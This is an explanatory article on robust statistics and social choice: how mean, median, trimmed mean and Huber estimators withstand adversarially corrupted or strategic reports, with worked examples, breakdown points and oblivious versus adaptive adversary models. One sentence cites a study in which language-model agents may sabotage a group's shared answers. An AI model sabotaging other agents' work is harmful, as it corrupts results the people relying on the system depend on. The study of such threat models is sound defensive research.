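# Estimating from adversarially corrupted data, and the parallel with strategic voting

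## Combining reports when some may be false

Robust statistics studies how estimates behave when part of the data departs from the assumptions behind them. Social choice theory studies rules for turning a group's votes into one decision. Both need a rule for combining a list of reports into one answer, where a report is whatever a person or instrument submits, true or not. A report may be false because someone made a mistake or wanted to influence the answer.

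Suppose one hundred people each report a quantity whose true value is 50. Honest reports follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so about two thirds of them fall between 40 and 60. An adversary controls ten of the hundred reports and chooses them to make the estimate wrong, so the corrupted fraction, ε, is 0.1. If the ninety honest reports average 50 and the adversary submits 350 ten times, the total is 90 × 50 + 10 × 350 = 8,000 and the average is 80. Only about one honest report in 740 would be that high. The adversary could also produce this average with one report. If the other ninety-nine average 50, a single report of 3,050 brings the total to the same 8,000.

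Loh (2023) shows in the lectures *Robust statistics* that the error in the average is the corrupted fraction multiplied by the average distance of the false reports from the truth. A tenth of the reports at a distance of 300 cause the same error as a hundredth of them at a distance of 3,000. Because averaging doesn't limit this distance, the error can be arbitrarily large.

### Two estimates and how to score them

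The sample mean is the sum of the reports divided by their number. The sample median is the middle report when they are sorted in ascending order or, if the number of reports is even, usually the point halfway between the middle two. With ten false reports of 350 at the top of the list, the 50th and 51st of the hundred are still honest. They are slightly above the centre of the ninety honest reports, at about 51.4. The median would be the same if the adversary submitted 3.5 million ten times instead.

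Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, place the mean and the median in one family of rules, which explains why they respond differently to distant reports. Each rule raises the answer's distance from each report to some power q and picks the answer with the smallest total. With q = 2 the answer is the mean, and with q = 1 it is the median (for an odd number of reports). Squaring the distances makes a report pull harder on the answer the further away it is. Without squaring, every report pulls equally hard, so only the number of reports on each side of the answer matters.

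To score an estimate, imagine repeating the whole exercise many times with fresh reports. The bias is the average of the estimates minus the true value. The standard error is the standard deviation of the estimates, or how much they scatter from one repetition to the next. The mean squared error is the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth, and it combines the other two:

mean squared error = bias² + standard error²

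When all hundred reports are honest, the mean and the median are both unbiased. For normal data with variance σ², the mean has a mean squared error of σ²/n, which no estimator improves on, and the median has one of about (π/2)σ²/n (Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah, 2016, *Truthful Univariate Estimators*). With σ = 10 and n = 100, these are 1 and 1.57. The standard errors are therefore 1 and 1.25, and the median of a hundred honest reports is roughly as precise as the mean of sixty-four.

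That loss of precision is small compared with the effect of the ten reports of 350, which raise the mean squared error of the mean to about 901, of which 900 is squared bias. They raise the median's mean squared error to a little under 4.

On clean data, though, the mean can be worth using. Visitors to a livestock exhibition in the west of England paid sixpence each to guess what an ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed, and the statistician Francis Galton analysed their entry cards in *Nature* in 1907. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked Galton's worksheets and found errors in the published numbers, which Dietrich and List still repeat. By the corrected figures, there were 787 usable entries, the ox weighed 1,197 lb, the median guess was 1,208 lb and the mean guess was 1,197 lb. Removing the most extreme guesses before averaging, a common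 precaution, moves the estimate away from the true weight and towards the median. The mean's exact match was partly luck, because the guesses had a standard deviation of about 62 lb, which gives the mean a standard error of a little over 2 lb.

The contest also gave every competitor a reason to be accurate, because the prizes went to those who guessed best. Galton thought that the entry fee had kept practical jokers away. One joker could have more than doubled the mean by guessing a million pounds.

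### Guesses as votes

Galton cared more about the median's fairness than its accuracy. A week before his article on the ox, he wrote to *Nature* about a jury settling damages and a council or committee fixing a sum of money. In both cases each member names a figure, and each should have equal authority. His biographer Karl Pearson describes these cases in the *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, and in the chapter *Statistical Investigations* he quotes Galton's objection that an average "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness". The median avoids this, and a majority of the voters would reject any other figure as either too high or too low.

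In modern terms, a profile is a list of votes, one from each voter, and a voting rule is a function that assigns an outcome to every possible profile. (Dietrich and List use the broader term "aggregation rule", which also covers expert panels and groups of animals choosing a direction of travel.) A vote might be a number, a grade, a candidate's name or a ranking of several candidates. Plurality rule, which picks whatever the most voters chose, works for all of these. The median requires options that can be ordered from low to high, so it works for numbers and grades. Averaging requires numbers on a scale that is not arbitrary. If experts could equally well measure an earthquake's severity on a linear or a logarithmic scale, the average of their estimates would depend on which scale they used.

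When the votes are numbers, the sample mean and the sample median are voting rules, but the standard for judging them depends on the setting. At the cattle show, anyone could check the estimate against the ox's weight, so mean squared error makes sense. A council that votes on a grant may have no such fact to find, only members who want different sums, and mean squared error then has no obvious meaning. Dietrich and List accordingly treat tracking the truth and withstanding strategic votes as separate demands on a rule, and a rule may meet one and fail the other.

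### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The mean and the median treat all reports alike, wherever they come from, but a Bayesian needs a view about the source. The Bayesian starts with a prior, which is a probability for each hypothesis before any report comes in. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of getting the report received if that hypothesis were true. For each hypothesis, the Bayesian multiplies the prior by the likelihood, then rescales the results to add up to one. This gives the posterior, which is the probability of each hypothesis given the report.

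A valve has a prior probability of 0.3 of being open and 0.7 of being closed. An inspector who is right four times out of five, whichever state the valve is in, reports that it is open. Multiplying each prior by the probability of that report gives 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for "open" and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for "closed". The posterior probability that the valve is open is 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.63.

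Suppose the inspector always reports the opposite of what he saw, and the Bayesian knows it. A report of "open" then has probability 0.2 if the valve is open and 0.8 if it is closed, and the posterior falls to 0.06/0.62, or about 0.10. An honest report of "closed" would have given the same posterior, so the Bayesian learns as much from the lie as from the truth. A dishonest inspector does better to toss a coin and lie only on heads. Each report then has probability 0.5 whether the valve is open or closed, so the posterior stays at 0.3. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for networks in which a central station combines yes-or-no reports from many sensors. Once the station can identify the hostile sensors, they do more damage by flipping their reports half the time than by flipping every one.

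The condition "and the Bayesian knows it" is demanding because the calculation needs a probability for every report under every hypothesis, including each lie a dishonest source might tell.

### Four sources of false reports

A report can miss the truth through honest random error, when the reporter works only from an imperfect observation and wants only to be right. Most of the ox-guessers were like this. If their errors are independent and equally likely to fall on either side of the truth, they tend to cancel, which is why the standard error of the mean shrinks as the number of reports grows.

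Gross mistakes are larger and rarer, but still fairly common. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, lists blunders in measuring, wrong decimal points, copying errors and accidentally measuring a member of a different population. People make these mistakes unknowingly and without any aim. Typing a single honest 50 as 500 moves the mean of a hundred reports by 4.5, more than four standard errors. Hampel collected figures from several fields. A spot check of medical data in a clinic found 8 to 12 per cent gross errors, and a study of seismogram readings found 5 per cent certain and another 2 per cent suspected. He concluded that 5 to 10 per cent of wrong values is the rule. A later overview, Hampel (2001), *Robust statistics*, gives a range of 1 to 10 per cent for routine scientific data. Ordinary carelessness can therefore produce ten bad reports in a hundred.

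Unlike a careless reporter, an adversary wants the estimate to be wrong. It may know which rule will combine the reports, what the honest reporters have submitted, and what its accomplices will submit. Accidental errors scatter, so some offset others, but the ten reports of 350 all push the estimate in the same direction because one party chose them together. In the more demanding of the standard models that Kamath (2024) describes in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, the adversary inspects the whole sample before deciding which points to replace and with what.

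A strategic reporter misreports to bring the outcome closer to what they want, not to cause harm for its own sake. Caragiannis and colleagues use the example of a building whose managers ask the occupants for their ideal temperature and set the thermostat to the mean of the answers. An occupant who likes warmth gains by naming a figure far above the temperature they prefer. In the running example, suppose one person wants the outcome to be 60 while the other ninety-nine reports average 50. An honest report of 60 yields a mean of 50.1, while a report of 1,050 yields exactly 60. A strategic reporter would go no higher, because the mean would then overshoot 60, but an adversary has no reason to stop there. Hitting 60 exactly requires knowing what the others reported, but exaggerating in the right direction requires only a fair guess that their average is too low.

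A strategic reporter harms everyone else only as a side effect, but the harm can be large. *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* (2026) analyses this for a group of agents that jointly estimate a mean by exchanging repeated small corrections. One agent multiplies all its corrections by a constant. With ten agents and a constant of 11, the paper's formulas show the shared estimate moving halfway towards the cheating agent's own value in the long run. That agent's squared error falls to a quarter of what it was, while the group's overall error rises.

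Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005) used a different classification in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, which studied networks of computers that belong to different owners. Altruistic machines follow the protocol even when they would gain by deviating. Rational machines deviate if and only if they gain by it. Byzantine machines may do anything, whether because they are broken or because their owners want to harm the system, so gross mistakes and malice fall into the same class. The model also counts self-interested machines that collude as Byzantine.

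It is practical to treat accident and malice together because the recipient of a report often cannot tell them apart. A report of 350 might come from an adversary, from someone who wants a higher outcome, or from a typist who dropped the decimal point from 35.0. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) assumes that when language models exchange answers, the reliable ones cannot distinguish a neighbour that hallucinates from one that is sabotaging the group. Even an extreme report may be true. Hampel's later overview mentions a survey point that seems to have moved suddenly, which may be a measuring error or a real shift in the ground.

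### What a rule can and cannot promise

The mean has no guaranteed accuracy when some reports are false, because a single false report can move it any distance. Statisticians describe this weakness using the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of corrupted reports that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. Kamath shows that if the data are normal and a fraction ε of the n reports is corrupted, with ε below one third, the median's error is, with 95 per cent probability, at most a constant times (1/√n + ε) standard deviations. No estimator can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. In the running example, both terms are 0.1. Quadrupling the number of reports would halve the first term but leave the second unchanged.

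Any guarantee of this kind also depends on what one assumes about the liars. A bound that holds against every possible lie requires only a limit on the number of liars. A sharper answer requires knowing what they want, and then the choice of rule affects which lies they tell. In *Game of Coding* (2026), a data collector announces how it will accept and combine reports, and an adversary then picks the noise that best serves its own aims. If the pattern of noise were fixed, the collector would do best with the estimator that minimises mean squared error for that pattern. But an adversary that anticipates this estimator may switch to a pattern that leaves the collector worse off. Whether the error-minimising estimator is still the best choice in the full game is an open problem.

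A rule can remove the reason to lie without resisting lies. The median seems to do both. Someone who wants an outcome above the current median gains nothing by reporting a still higher number, and a report below the median can only move the outcome the wrong way. Taking the highest report as the outcome also removes the reason to lie. This rule belongs to a class that Dietrich and List show to be strategyproof, which means that no one can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. The person with the highest preferred value gets that value by being honest, and everyone else could only push the outcome further above what they want. Yet one adversary who submits 3,050 makes the outcome 3,050. *Network Intervention by Polling Strategic Agents* (2026) notes that its own strategyproof mechanisms also need not withstand participants who lie against their own interest, and proposes that some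 participants audit the reports of others.

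## Random error compared with corruption chosen by an adversary

Independent errors partly cancel, so the errors in n honest reports add up to about σ√n, not σn, where σ is the standard deviation of each report. Dividing by n gives the standard error of the mean, σ/√n. In the running example, it falls from 1 for 100 reports to 0.1 for 10,000.

Wild reports can cancel too if nobody coordinates them. Suppose ten of the hundred reports are wildly wrong, each as likely to be far too high as far too low. On average, five land on each side and the median stays where it was, but the split varies from sample to sample, which adds a scatter of about 0.44 to the median. With 1,000 wild reports among 10,000, the added scatter is 0.044. But if one party controls the wild reports and makes them all too high, the median moves by about 1.4 in both cases.

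The mean behaves similarly when someone replaces honest reports. Iverson, Kamath and colleagues (2026) rank adversaries by strength in *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity*. The weakest adversary picks reports at random and replaces them with fresh honest ones. Replacing 10 of 100 reports this way typically changes the mean by about 0.45, and replacing 1,000 of 10,000 changes it by about 0.045. The strongest adversary chooses which reports to replace and what to replace them with. They prove that, for at least some true values, this adversary can move any estimator about as accurate as the mean on clean normal data by an amount proportional to the corrupted fraction. A larger sample does not reduce that amount.

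A statistician who knows how random corruption arises can correct for it, even if the errors don't cancel out. Diakonikolas and Kane (2023), in the textbook chapter *Introduction to Robust Statistics*, point out that a known error process is part of the model, so its effect can be calculated and subtracted. Suppose 60 per cent of people answer "yes" to a question and a faulty scanner flips each answer with probability 0.1. The scanner then records 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58 per cent "yes". Anyone who knows the flip rate can recover the true share, (0.58 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.6, with only sampling error remaining. If an adversary submits a tenth of the answers instead, a recorded 58 per cent could come from an honest share as low as 53.3 per cent (all the false answers were "yes") or as high as 64.4 per cent (all were "no"). Collecting more answers does not narrow that range. Blanc, Huang and colleagues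 (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, describe the same contrast for programs that learn to classify examples. Many of these programs can reach any desired accuracy when labels flip at random less than half the time, but when an adversary picks the errors, the programs' error rate essentially cannot fall below the noise rate.

In Kamath's bound for the median, the term 1/√n comes from sampling error and the term ε from corruption chosen by an adversary. The two are equal when ε = 1/√n, so that √n of the n reports are false, such as 10 in 100, 100 in 10,000 or 1,000 in a million. As the sample grows, the adversary needs more false reports to match the sampling term, but they make up a smaller share of the total.

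### What the adversary sees and when it commits

Peter Huber introduced the oldest of the standard models in 1964. Under Huber contamination, every report is an independent draw from the mixture

(1 − ε)D + εE

where D is the distribution of honest reports and E is a distribution that the adversary chooses. The adversary may know D and the rule that will combine the reports. It must fix E before any reports exist, however, and it never sees an honest one. Chance decides which reports are false and how many there are. With n = 100 and ε = 0.1, the number is 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 3.

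Huber's adversary can add false reports but cannot choose which honest ones go missing. In the total-variation model, it can do both. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. The adversary may replace D with any distribution within distance ε of it, which amounts to moving up to ε of the honest probability elsewhere. If ε is 0.1, for example, it could replace the lowest tenth of honest reports with very high ones. It must still choose the new distribution before the data exist. The model also covers a case with no adversary, in which the honest reports do not quite follow the bell curve that the statistician assumed. Hopkins (2026), in the MIT lecture *Robust Statistics*, calls this misspecification the original statistical motivation for the subject.

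Under strong contamination, the adversary knows the rule and sees all n honest reports before it replaces up to εn of them with whatever it likes.

Other models fall in between. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) uses one in which the adversary writes its εn false reports in advance but can coordinate them, whereas in Huber's model they are drawn independently. In "malicious noise", from machine learning, reports arrive one at a time, and each has probability ε of being one the adversary can overwrite, knowing the earlier reports but not the later ones. Someone posting fake reviews on a public website is in roughly this position. Researchers call an adversary oblivious if it commits before seeing the data and adaptive if it sees the data first. The names of the models are less settled. Machine-learning papers call strong contamination "nasty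 noise", and Hopkins's lecture notes use Huber's name for it.

### The median when a tenth of the reports are false

Let Φ(z) be the probability that a normal variable falls less than z standard deviations above its mean. Under Huber contamination with ε = 0.1, the adversary does most damage to the median by placing all its reports far above everyone else's. Everything below the new median is then honest. Honest reports make up 0.9 of the total, so the median lies z standard deviations above 50, where

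0.9 × Φ(z) = 0.5

This gives Φ(z) = 0.556 and z = 0.14. With a standard deviation of 10, the median shifts by 1.4.

If the adversary now replaces the ten lowest of a hundred honest reports with ten very high ones, the 50th and 51st reports on the new list are the 60th and 61st on the old one. The median therefore moves to the 60th percentile of the honest reports. Since Φ(0.253) = 0.6, the shift is about 2.5. Replacing reports does more damage than adding them because each replacement removes a report from below the median and adds one above it. A Huber adversary would need a sixth of all reports to cause the same shift.

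Strong contamination can't make the median's error much larger. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that, with high probability, the median of the corrupted sample lies between the (½ − ε)-quantile and the (½ + ε)-quantile of the honest distribution, give or take a sampling term of order 1/√n. (The q-quantile is the value below which a fraction q of the distribution lies.) At ε = 0.1 these are the 40 and 60 per cent points, which are 47.5 and 52.5. No estimator can avoid an error of order ε, because an adversary can make the data look the same under two slightly different true values.

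The median of n honest reports has a standard error of about 1.25σ/√n. For small ε, Huber contamination can shift the median by about 1.25σ × ε/(1 − ε). The constant is the same because both quantities depend on the density of honest reports near the centre. The shift therefore equals the standard error when ε is very close to 1/√n. An adversary that can replace reports needs only about half that fraction to cause the same shift.

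| Number of reports | Standard error of the median, clean data | Shift under Huber contamination, ε = 0.1 | Shift when the lowest tenth become very high | False reports at which the Huber shift equals the standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.25 | 1.4 | 2.5 | about 9 |
| 10,000 | 0.125 | 1.4 | 2.5 | about 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0125 | 1.4 | 2.5 | about 1,000 |

With a hundred reports, the shift of 1.4 is hard to distinguish from sampling error. With 10,000 reports, it is eleven standard errors, and the shift of 2.5 is twenty. A statistician who ignored the possibility of corruption would report a median of 51.4, give or take 0.25, and rule out the true value of 50 with great confidence. Hampel's figure of 1 to 10 per cent gross errors in routine data suggests that, if all such errors were in the same direction, their effect would overtake sampling error somewhere between a hundred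 and 10,000 reports.

The bias persists because the adversary controls the exact values of its reports. *Learning Mixture Models via Efficient High-dimensional Sparse Fourier Transforms* (2026) gives an estimator whose error shrinks to zero against a weaker, "noise-oblivious" adversary. This adversary chooses where each false report is centred, but random error from the same distribution then affects false and honest reports alike. Since the statistician knows that distribution, the estimator can undo the error's effect and recover the centre of the honest reports. For normal errors, however, the number of reports needed for the paper's guarantee grows exponentially with the square of the desired precision.

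### How much it helps to see the data

The median shifts by 2.5 rather than 1.4 because the adversary can remove honest reports, not because it can see the data. An adversary in the total-variation model also shifts the median by 2.5 without seeing any reports, because it can arrange in advance for the lowest tenth to disappear.

Seeing the data lets the adversary choose which way to push based on the sample. Suppose it knows that the true value is 50 and only wants the error to be large. It pushes up if the honest median is 51 and down if the honest median is 49. The sampling error, about 1.0 on average for a hundred reports, then always adds to the error the adversary causes, and the average total error is about 3.5. An oblivious adversary must pick a direction beforehand, so the sampling error offsets its push half the time and the average error stays near 2.5. With 10,000 reports the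 sampling error is a tenth as large, and seeing the data raises the average error only from 2.5 to about 2.6.

Removing honest reports can matter much more in other problems. Blanc, Huang and colleagues compared malicious noise, where chance decides which examples the adversary may overwrite, with nasty noise, where the adversary chooses them. They considered learners that know the distribution of the inputs and must finish in reasonable (polynomial) time. For any ratio, however large, they constructed a learning problem in which the tolerable rate of malicious noise is that many times the tolerable rate of nasty noise. The result assumes, as most of cryptography does, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. The gap disappears for learners that must work for every distribution of inputs.

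Canonne and colleagues found a problem in which seeing the data helps the adversary. Each observation is a list of d numbers, all with normal errors of standard deviation 1. The task is to decide whether the vector of true means is zero or at least α from zero. On clean data this takes about √d/α² observations, whereas estimating the means to within α takes about d/α². The usual test averages the observations and checks whether the result is further from zero than chance would explain.

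A single false observation can defeat that test, even after someone has discarded the obvious outliers. The adversary adds up the honest observations and submits one of ordinary length that points in the same direction as their sum. When there are far more dimensions than observations, this lengthens the average enough to look like a real effect. An oblivious adversary doesn't know the direction of the sum, and in many dimensions a direction picked in advance is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to it, so this adversary can only line up its false observations with one another.

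Better tests exist against both adversaries, and Canonne and colleagues worked out how much data the best ones need. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the number of observations against an adaptive adversary is the larger of

√d/α² and dε²/α⁴

The corresponding number against an oblivious adversary is the largest of

√d/α², dε³/α⁴ and min(d^(2/3)ε^(2/3)/α^(8/3), dε/α²)

With a million dimensions, α = 0.001 and ε = 0.0001, these formulas give a billion observations against the oblivious adversary and ten billion against the adaptive one. In the most extreme cases, a task that needs n observations against an oblivious adversary needs about n^(4/3) against an adaptive one. The adaptive figure holds even for an adversary that can only add observations, so removal does not explain the difference here.

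The advantage holds only in a fairly narrow setting. Estimating the means, rather than testing whether they are zero, takes about d/α² observations against either adversary. The better test against oblivious adversaries also relies on a step that is too slow for large problems. Canonne and colleagues give strong evidence that every fast test needs as much data against an oblivious adversary as against an adaptive one.

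### Hiding the data by sampling from it

Blanc, Lange and colleagues conjectured that the two kinds of adversary are equivalent up to polynomial factors in sample size. In *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021), they proved this for adversaries that only add data and for a restricted class of algorithms. In *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2026, first released in 2024), Blanc and Valiant proved it for every type of corruption in which the adversary has a budget for changing reports.

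Their construction starts with any algorithm that works on n reports against an oblivious adversary. It collects a much larger number of reports, m, which the adaptive adversary can inspect and corrupt. It then draws n of the m reports at random, without replacement, and runs the original algorithm on those alone. The adversary sees all the data but must act before the draw, so it cannot tailor its corruptions to the n reports the algorithm uses.

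This idea is harder to prove than it sounds. Blanc and Valiant give an example in which each report is a fair coin toss, 0 or 1, and the adversary may change up to half of them. It looks at the sample and changes whichever value is rarer, so that all the reports agree. Two reports drawn at random are then both 0 or both 1, each with probability one half. An oblivious adversary with a fixed plan cannot imitate this, because it has to pick one distribution, and the two reports are then independent draws from it. An oblivious adversary can imitate it exactly if it first tosses a coin to decide whether to submit all zeros or all ones.

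Blanc and Valiant show that such a randomised plan can always come close to matching the adaptive adversary. Their main step is to fix the values of a modest number of the m reports, which makes small groups of the remaining reports almost independent, as they would be under an oblivious adversary. Randomising gives the oblivious adversary no extra power, since a mixture of plans can do no more damage than the worst plan in it. An algorithm that withstands every fixed plan therefore also withstands the adaptive adversary if it is run on a random subsample.

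The sample has to be this large:

m = O(n⁴(ln k)²/δ⁴)

Here k is the number of values into which the adversary can change any one report, and δ is how far the two cases may differ in the probability of any given outcome. If the adversary can only delete reports, k is 2. For measurements on a continuous scale, one first rounds them to a finite number of digits, and the formula depends on k only through its logarithm. The power of n adds the most to the number of reports required. With n = 100, k = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives about 48 trillion reports, multiplied by a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. The theorem therefore establishes which tasks are possible with polynomially more data, but it can't be used to decide how many reports to collect.

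Subsampling also does not remove the bias that an oblivious adversary can cause. If a statistician draws 100 reports from 10,000 after the adversary has replaced the lowest tenth, the median of the hundred is still about 2.5 too high on average. Subsampling only prevents the adversary from exploiting the sampling error of that particular hundred. For the median, using all 10,000 reports is better because it reduces the sampling error itself.

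### What secrecy is worth

An adversary that cannot see the data must be oblivious, so Canonne and colleagues suggest secrecy as a partial defence when an attacker can add false examples to a machine-learning system's training data. Blanc and Valiant instead interpret their own theorem as showing that private data is not much more robust than public data. These views are compatible because secrecy can reduce the amount of data a task requires, but when each report can take only finitely many values, it cannot make an otherwise impossible task possible.

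The saving can still be large. Blanc and Valiant consider a lottery in which each report is a ticket number drawn at random from those in use, and the task is to estimate how many are in use, out of at most M. Repeated numbers turn up sooner when fewer tickets are in use, so the statistician can use them to estimate the total. Against an oblivious adversary that deletes some of the reports, about √M reports are enough, apart from logarithmic factors. An adaptive adversary can delete exactly the repeats, and the statistician then needs about M reports. If M is a million, secrecy reduces the number of reports needed from roughly a million to roughly a thousand.

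The equivalence can fail altogether when the data can take infinitely many values. In *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) constructed a family of distributions that a learner can identify to within an error proportional to ε when an oblivious adversary adds false data. If the adversary sees the sample first, no amount of data is enough. They describe the problem as somewhat contrived, and Blanc and Valiant's theorem would apply again if the data were rounded to finitely many values.

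For the simpler task of deciding which of two known distributions produced the data, hiding the data from the adversary helps very little. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, show that facing an adaptive adversary is no harder, up to a constant factor in sample size, than facing an oblivious one with a slightly larger corrupted fraction. Misjudging that fraction, ε, can matter far more. They give pairs of distributions for which a tiny relative increase in ε multiplies the required sample size n by a power of n. In other examples, a test designed for a slightly smaller ε than the true one becomes no better than guessing as the sample grows.

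## How far corrupted data can move an estimate

Ten false reports in a hundred can move the mean any distance, but they can move the median by only 1.4, or by 2.5 if the adversary can also remove honest reports. The breakdown point is only one measure of resistance to corruption, and an estimator can score well on one measure and badly on another. The influence function gives the effect of a tiny fraction of reports placed at one value. The maximum bias is the largest error that a given corrupted fraction can cause even with unlimited data.

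### Breakdown point

The breakdown point of an estimate from n reports is m/n, where m is the smallest number of reports that must be replaced with arbitrary values for the estimate to move without limit. *A Theoretical Framework for M-Posteriors* (Marusic, Avella Medina and Rush, 2025) uses this definition. Replacing one report can move the mean without limit, so the mean's breakdown point is 1/n, or 0.01 for a hundred reports.

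A trimmed mean discards a fixed number of the lowest and highest reports and averages the rest. If it drops ten of 100 reports at each end, it discards ten false reports with a value of 350, along with the ten lowest honest ones. An eleventh false report would remain, and the adversary could make it as large as it liked, so the breakdown point is 0.11. The median breaks down only at the 50th false report, which makes the 51st report on the sorted list false, so its breakdown point is 0.5.

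Some authors instead count the largest number of false reports that can't break the estimate, which is one fewer than the smallest number that can. *Short course on robust statistics* (Loh, 2025) uses this convention and gives the mean a breakdown point of 0.

The breakdown point does not measure errors that are large but bounded. With 49 very high reports and 51 honest ones, the median has not broken down, but it is near the top of the range of honest reports, about 20 points too high.

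### Why one half is the limit

A rule is translation-equivariant if adding the same amount to every report adds that amount to the answer. The mean, the median and the trimmed mean all have this property. Without it, the temperature chosen for a thermostat could depend on whether people reported in kelvin or Celsius.

Corrupting half the reports can move the estimate of any translation-equivariant rule arbitrarily far. *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, gives a short proof. Suppose, for contradiction, that corrupting any fifty of a hundred reports can move such a rule's estimate by at most some amount M.

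1. Take an honest sample and call the rule's answer T. Add 3M to every report to get a second sample. The answer is now T + 3M, and fifty corruptions of this sample can also move the answer by at most M.
2. Build a mixed sample from the first fifty reports of the original and the last fifty of the shifted copy.
3. The mixed sample differs from the original in only fifty places, so its answer is within M of T. It also differs from the shifted copy in only fifty places, so its answer is within M of T + 3M.
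4. No number is that close to both, so the rule cannot exist.

The proof works because half the data can be a shifted copy of the other half, and the mixed sample doesn't show which half is honest. For n reports, the exact upper limit is (n + 1)/2, rounded down, divided by n. This equals 1/2 when n is even and is slightly higher when n is odd, and the median reaches it. Rousseeuw traces the bound to work by David Donoho in 1982.

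Rules that are not translation-equivariant can exceed the limit, but not in a useful way. For example, a rule that always answers 50 never breaks down, but it would still answer 50 if the true value were 500.

### Influence function and maximum bias

Let F be the distribution of the reports and T(F) the answer a rule gives with unlimited data. The influence of a report at x is

IF(x) = limit of [T((1 − t)F + tδₓ) − T(F)] / t as t shrinks to 0

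where δₓ puts all its probability at x. For the mean in the running example, this is x − 50, which has no upper limit. For the median, it is 1/(2f) when x is above the median and −1/(2f) when x is below, where f is the density of honest reports at the median. Here that comes to 12.5 in either direction. If one per cent of the reports are at 350, the mean rises by 3 and the median by about 0.125.

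When the corrupted fraction ε is small, the maximum bias is roughly ε times the largest influence. For the median at ε = 0.1, this approximation gives 1.25, while the true maximum bias is 1.40. Hampel and his co-authors' rule of thumb is that the approximation is quite accurate for ε up to a quarter of the breakdown point and usable up to half of it.

For the trimmed mean, the influence function underestimates the shift by more as corruption grows. The trimmed mean's largest influence is 16.0, which predicts a shift of 0.80 from five very high reports in a hundred and 1.6 from ten. The actual shifts are 0.89 and 2.1. For twelve reports the prediction is 1.9, but the actual shift has no limit. The influence function describes only the effect of very small amounts of corruption, so it can't be used to find how much corruption makes the estimator fail.

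A curve of maximum bias against ε contains both of the other measures. Its slope at zero is normally the largest influence, and it becomes infinite at the breakdown point. *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings* (2025) recommends the curve as the more accurate description of how an estimator behaves. For the median under Huber contamination, the equation (1 − ε)Φ(z) = ½ gives the whole curve:

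| Corrupted fraction | Maximum bias of the median |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.4 |
| 0.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.3 | 5.7 |
| 0.4 | 9.7 |
| 0.49 | 20.6 |
| 0.499 | 28.8 |

The median's error grows slowly even when the corrupted fraction ε is close to one half, because the adversary has to move the median far into the thin tail of the bell curve. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) bounds the error by a constant times σ√log(1/(1 − 2ε)) for ε between a fifth and a half.

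### M-estimators and Huber's loss

M-estimators generalise the mean and the median. An M-estimator picks the answer θ that minimises the sum of ρ(xᵢ − θ) over all reports xᵢ, where ρ(t) is a loss function that the statistician chooses (t² for the mean, |t| for the median). The slope of ρ, usually written ψ, is each report's pull on the answer, and the pulls add up to zero at the chosen θ.

Huber's loss combines the two cases:

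ρ(t) = t²/2 if |t| ≤ k, and k|t| − k²/2 if |t| > k

In Huber's estimator, a report within k of the estimate pulls on it in proportion to its distance, as with the mean. Beyond k, the pull stays fixed at k regardless of distance, as with the median. Suppose five reports are 46, 49, 50, 55 and 350, and k = 10. The mean is 110 and the median is 50. Huber's estimator gives 52.5, where the pulls of −6.5, −3.5, −2.5, +2.5 and +10 sum to zero. Raising the last report to 3.5 million would leave the estimate at 52.5.

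A very large k gives the mean and a k near zero gives the median, but any fixed k in between has the same breakdown point as the median. *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators* (Huber, 1984) proves that an M-estimator has a breakdown point of 1/2 whenever ρ is symmetric and the pull is bounded and never decreases as the report increases. The MIT notes show that this remains true when the statistician does not know the standard deviation and estimates it from the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the reports from their own median. Dividing this distance by 0.6745 gives the standard deviation for normal data.

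In his 1964 paper, Huber chose k to make the worst-case variance as small as possible when the false reports are spread symmetrically around the true value. Loh gives the equation for the best k in standard deviations, where φ is the height of the standard bell curve:

2φ(k)/k − 2Φ(−k) = ε/(1 − ε)

With ε = 0.1 the solution is 1.14, or 11.4 points in the running example. For large samples, symmetric false reports can then raise the estimator's variance to at most 1.49σ²/n, compared with 1.94σ²/n for the median.

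### The smallest possible maximum bias

Symmetric false reports cause no bias, but an adversary has no reason to make them symmetric. Huber's 1964 paper also has a section on one-sided corruption, where he proved that the median has the smallest maximum bias of all translation-equivariant estimators. He played the result down and concentrated on variance. In *Min-Max Bias Robust M-Estimates of Scale*, Martin and Zamar (1986) call this section somewhat neglected and complain that later work mostly controlled bias only for vanishingly small amounts of corruption.

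Two normal distributions are enough to show why no estimator can do better. Suppose the true value is either 48.6 or 51.4, with a standard deviation of 10 in both cases. Call the two densities of honest reports f₁ and f₂. The adversary wants the data to follow the same distribution whichever value is true, and it can achieve this with

0.9 × the larger of f₁(x) and f₂(x)

This curve is 0.9f₁ to the left of 50 and 0.9f₂ to the right. The total variation distance between the two normal distributions is 1/9, so the area under the larger of the two densities at each point is 10/9. Multiplying by 0.9 makes the area 1, as a probability distribution requires. If the true value is 48.6, honest reports contribute 0.9f₁ and the adversary uses the remaining tenth to fill the gap above 50. If the true value is 51.4, the adversary fills the matching gap below 50.

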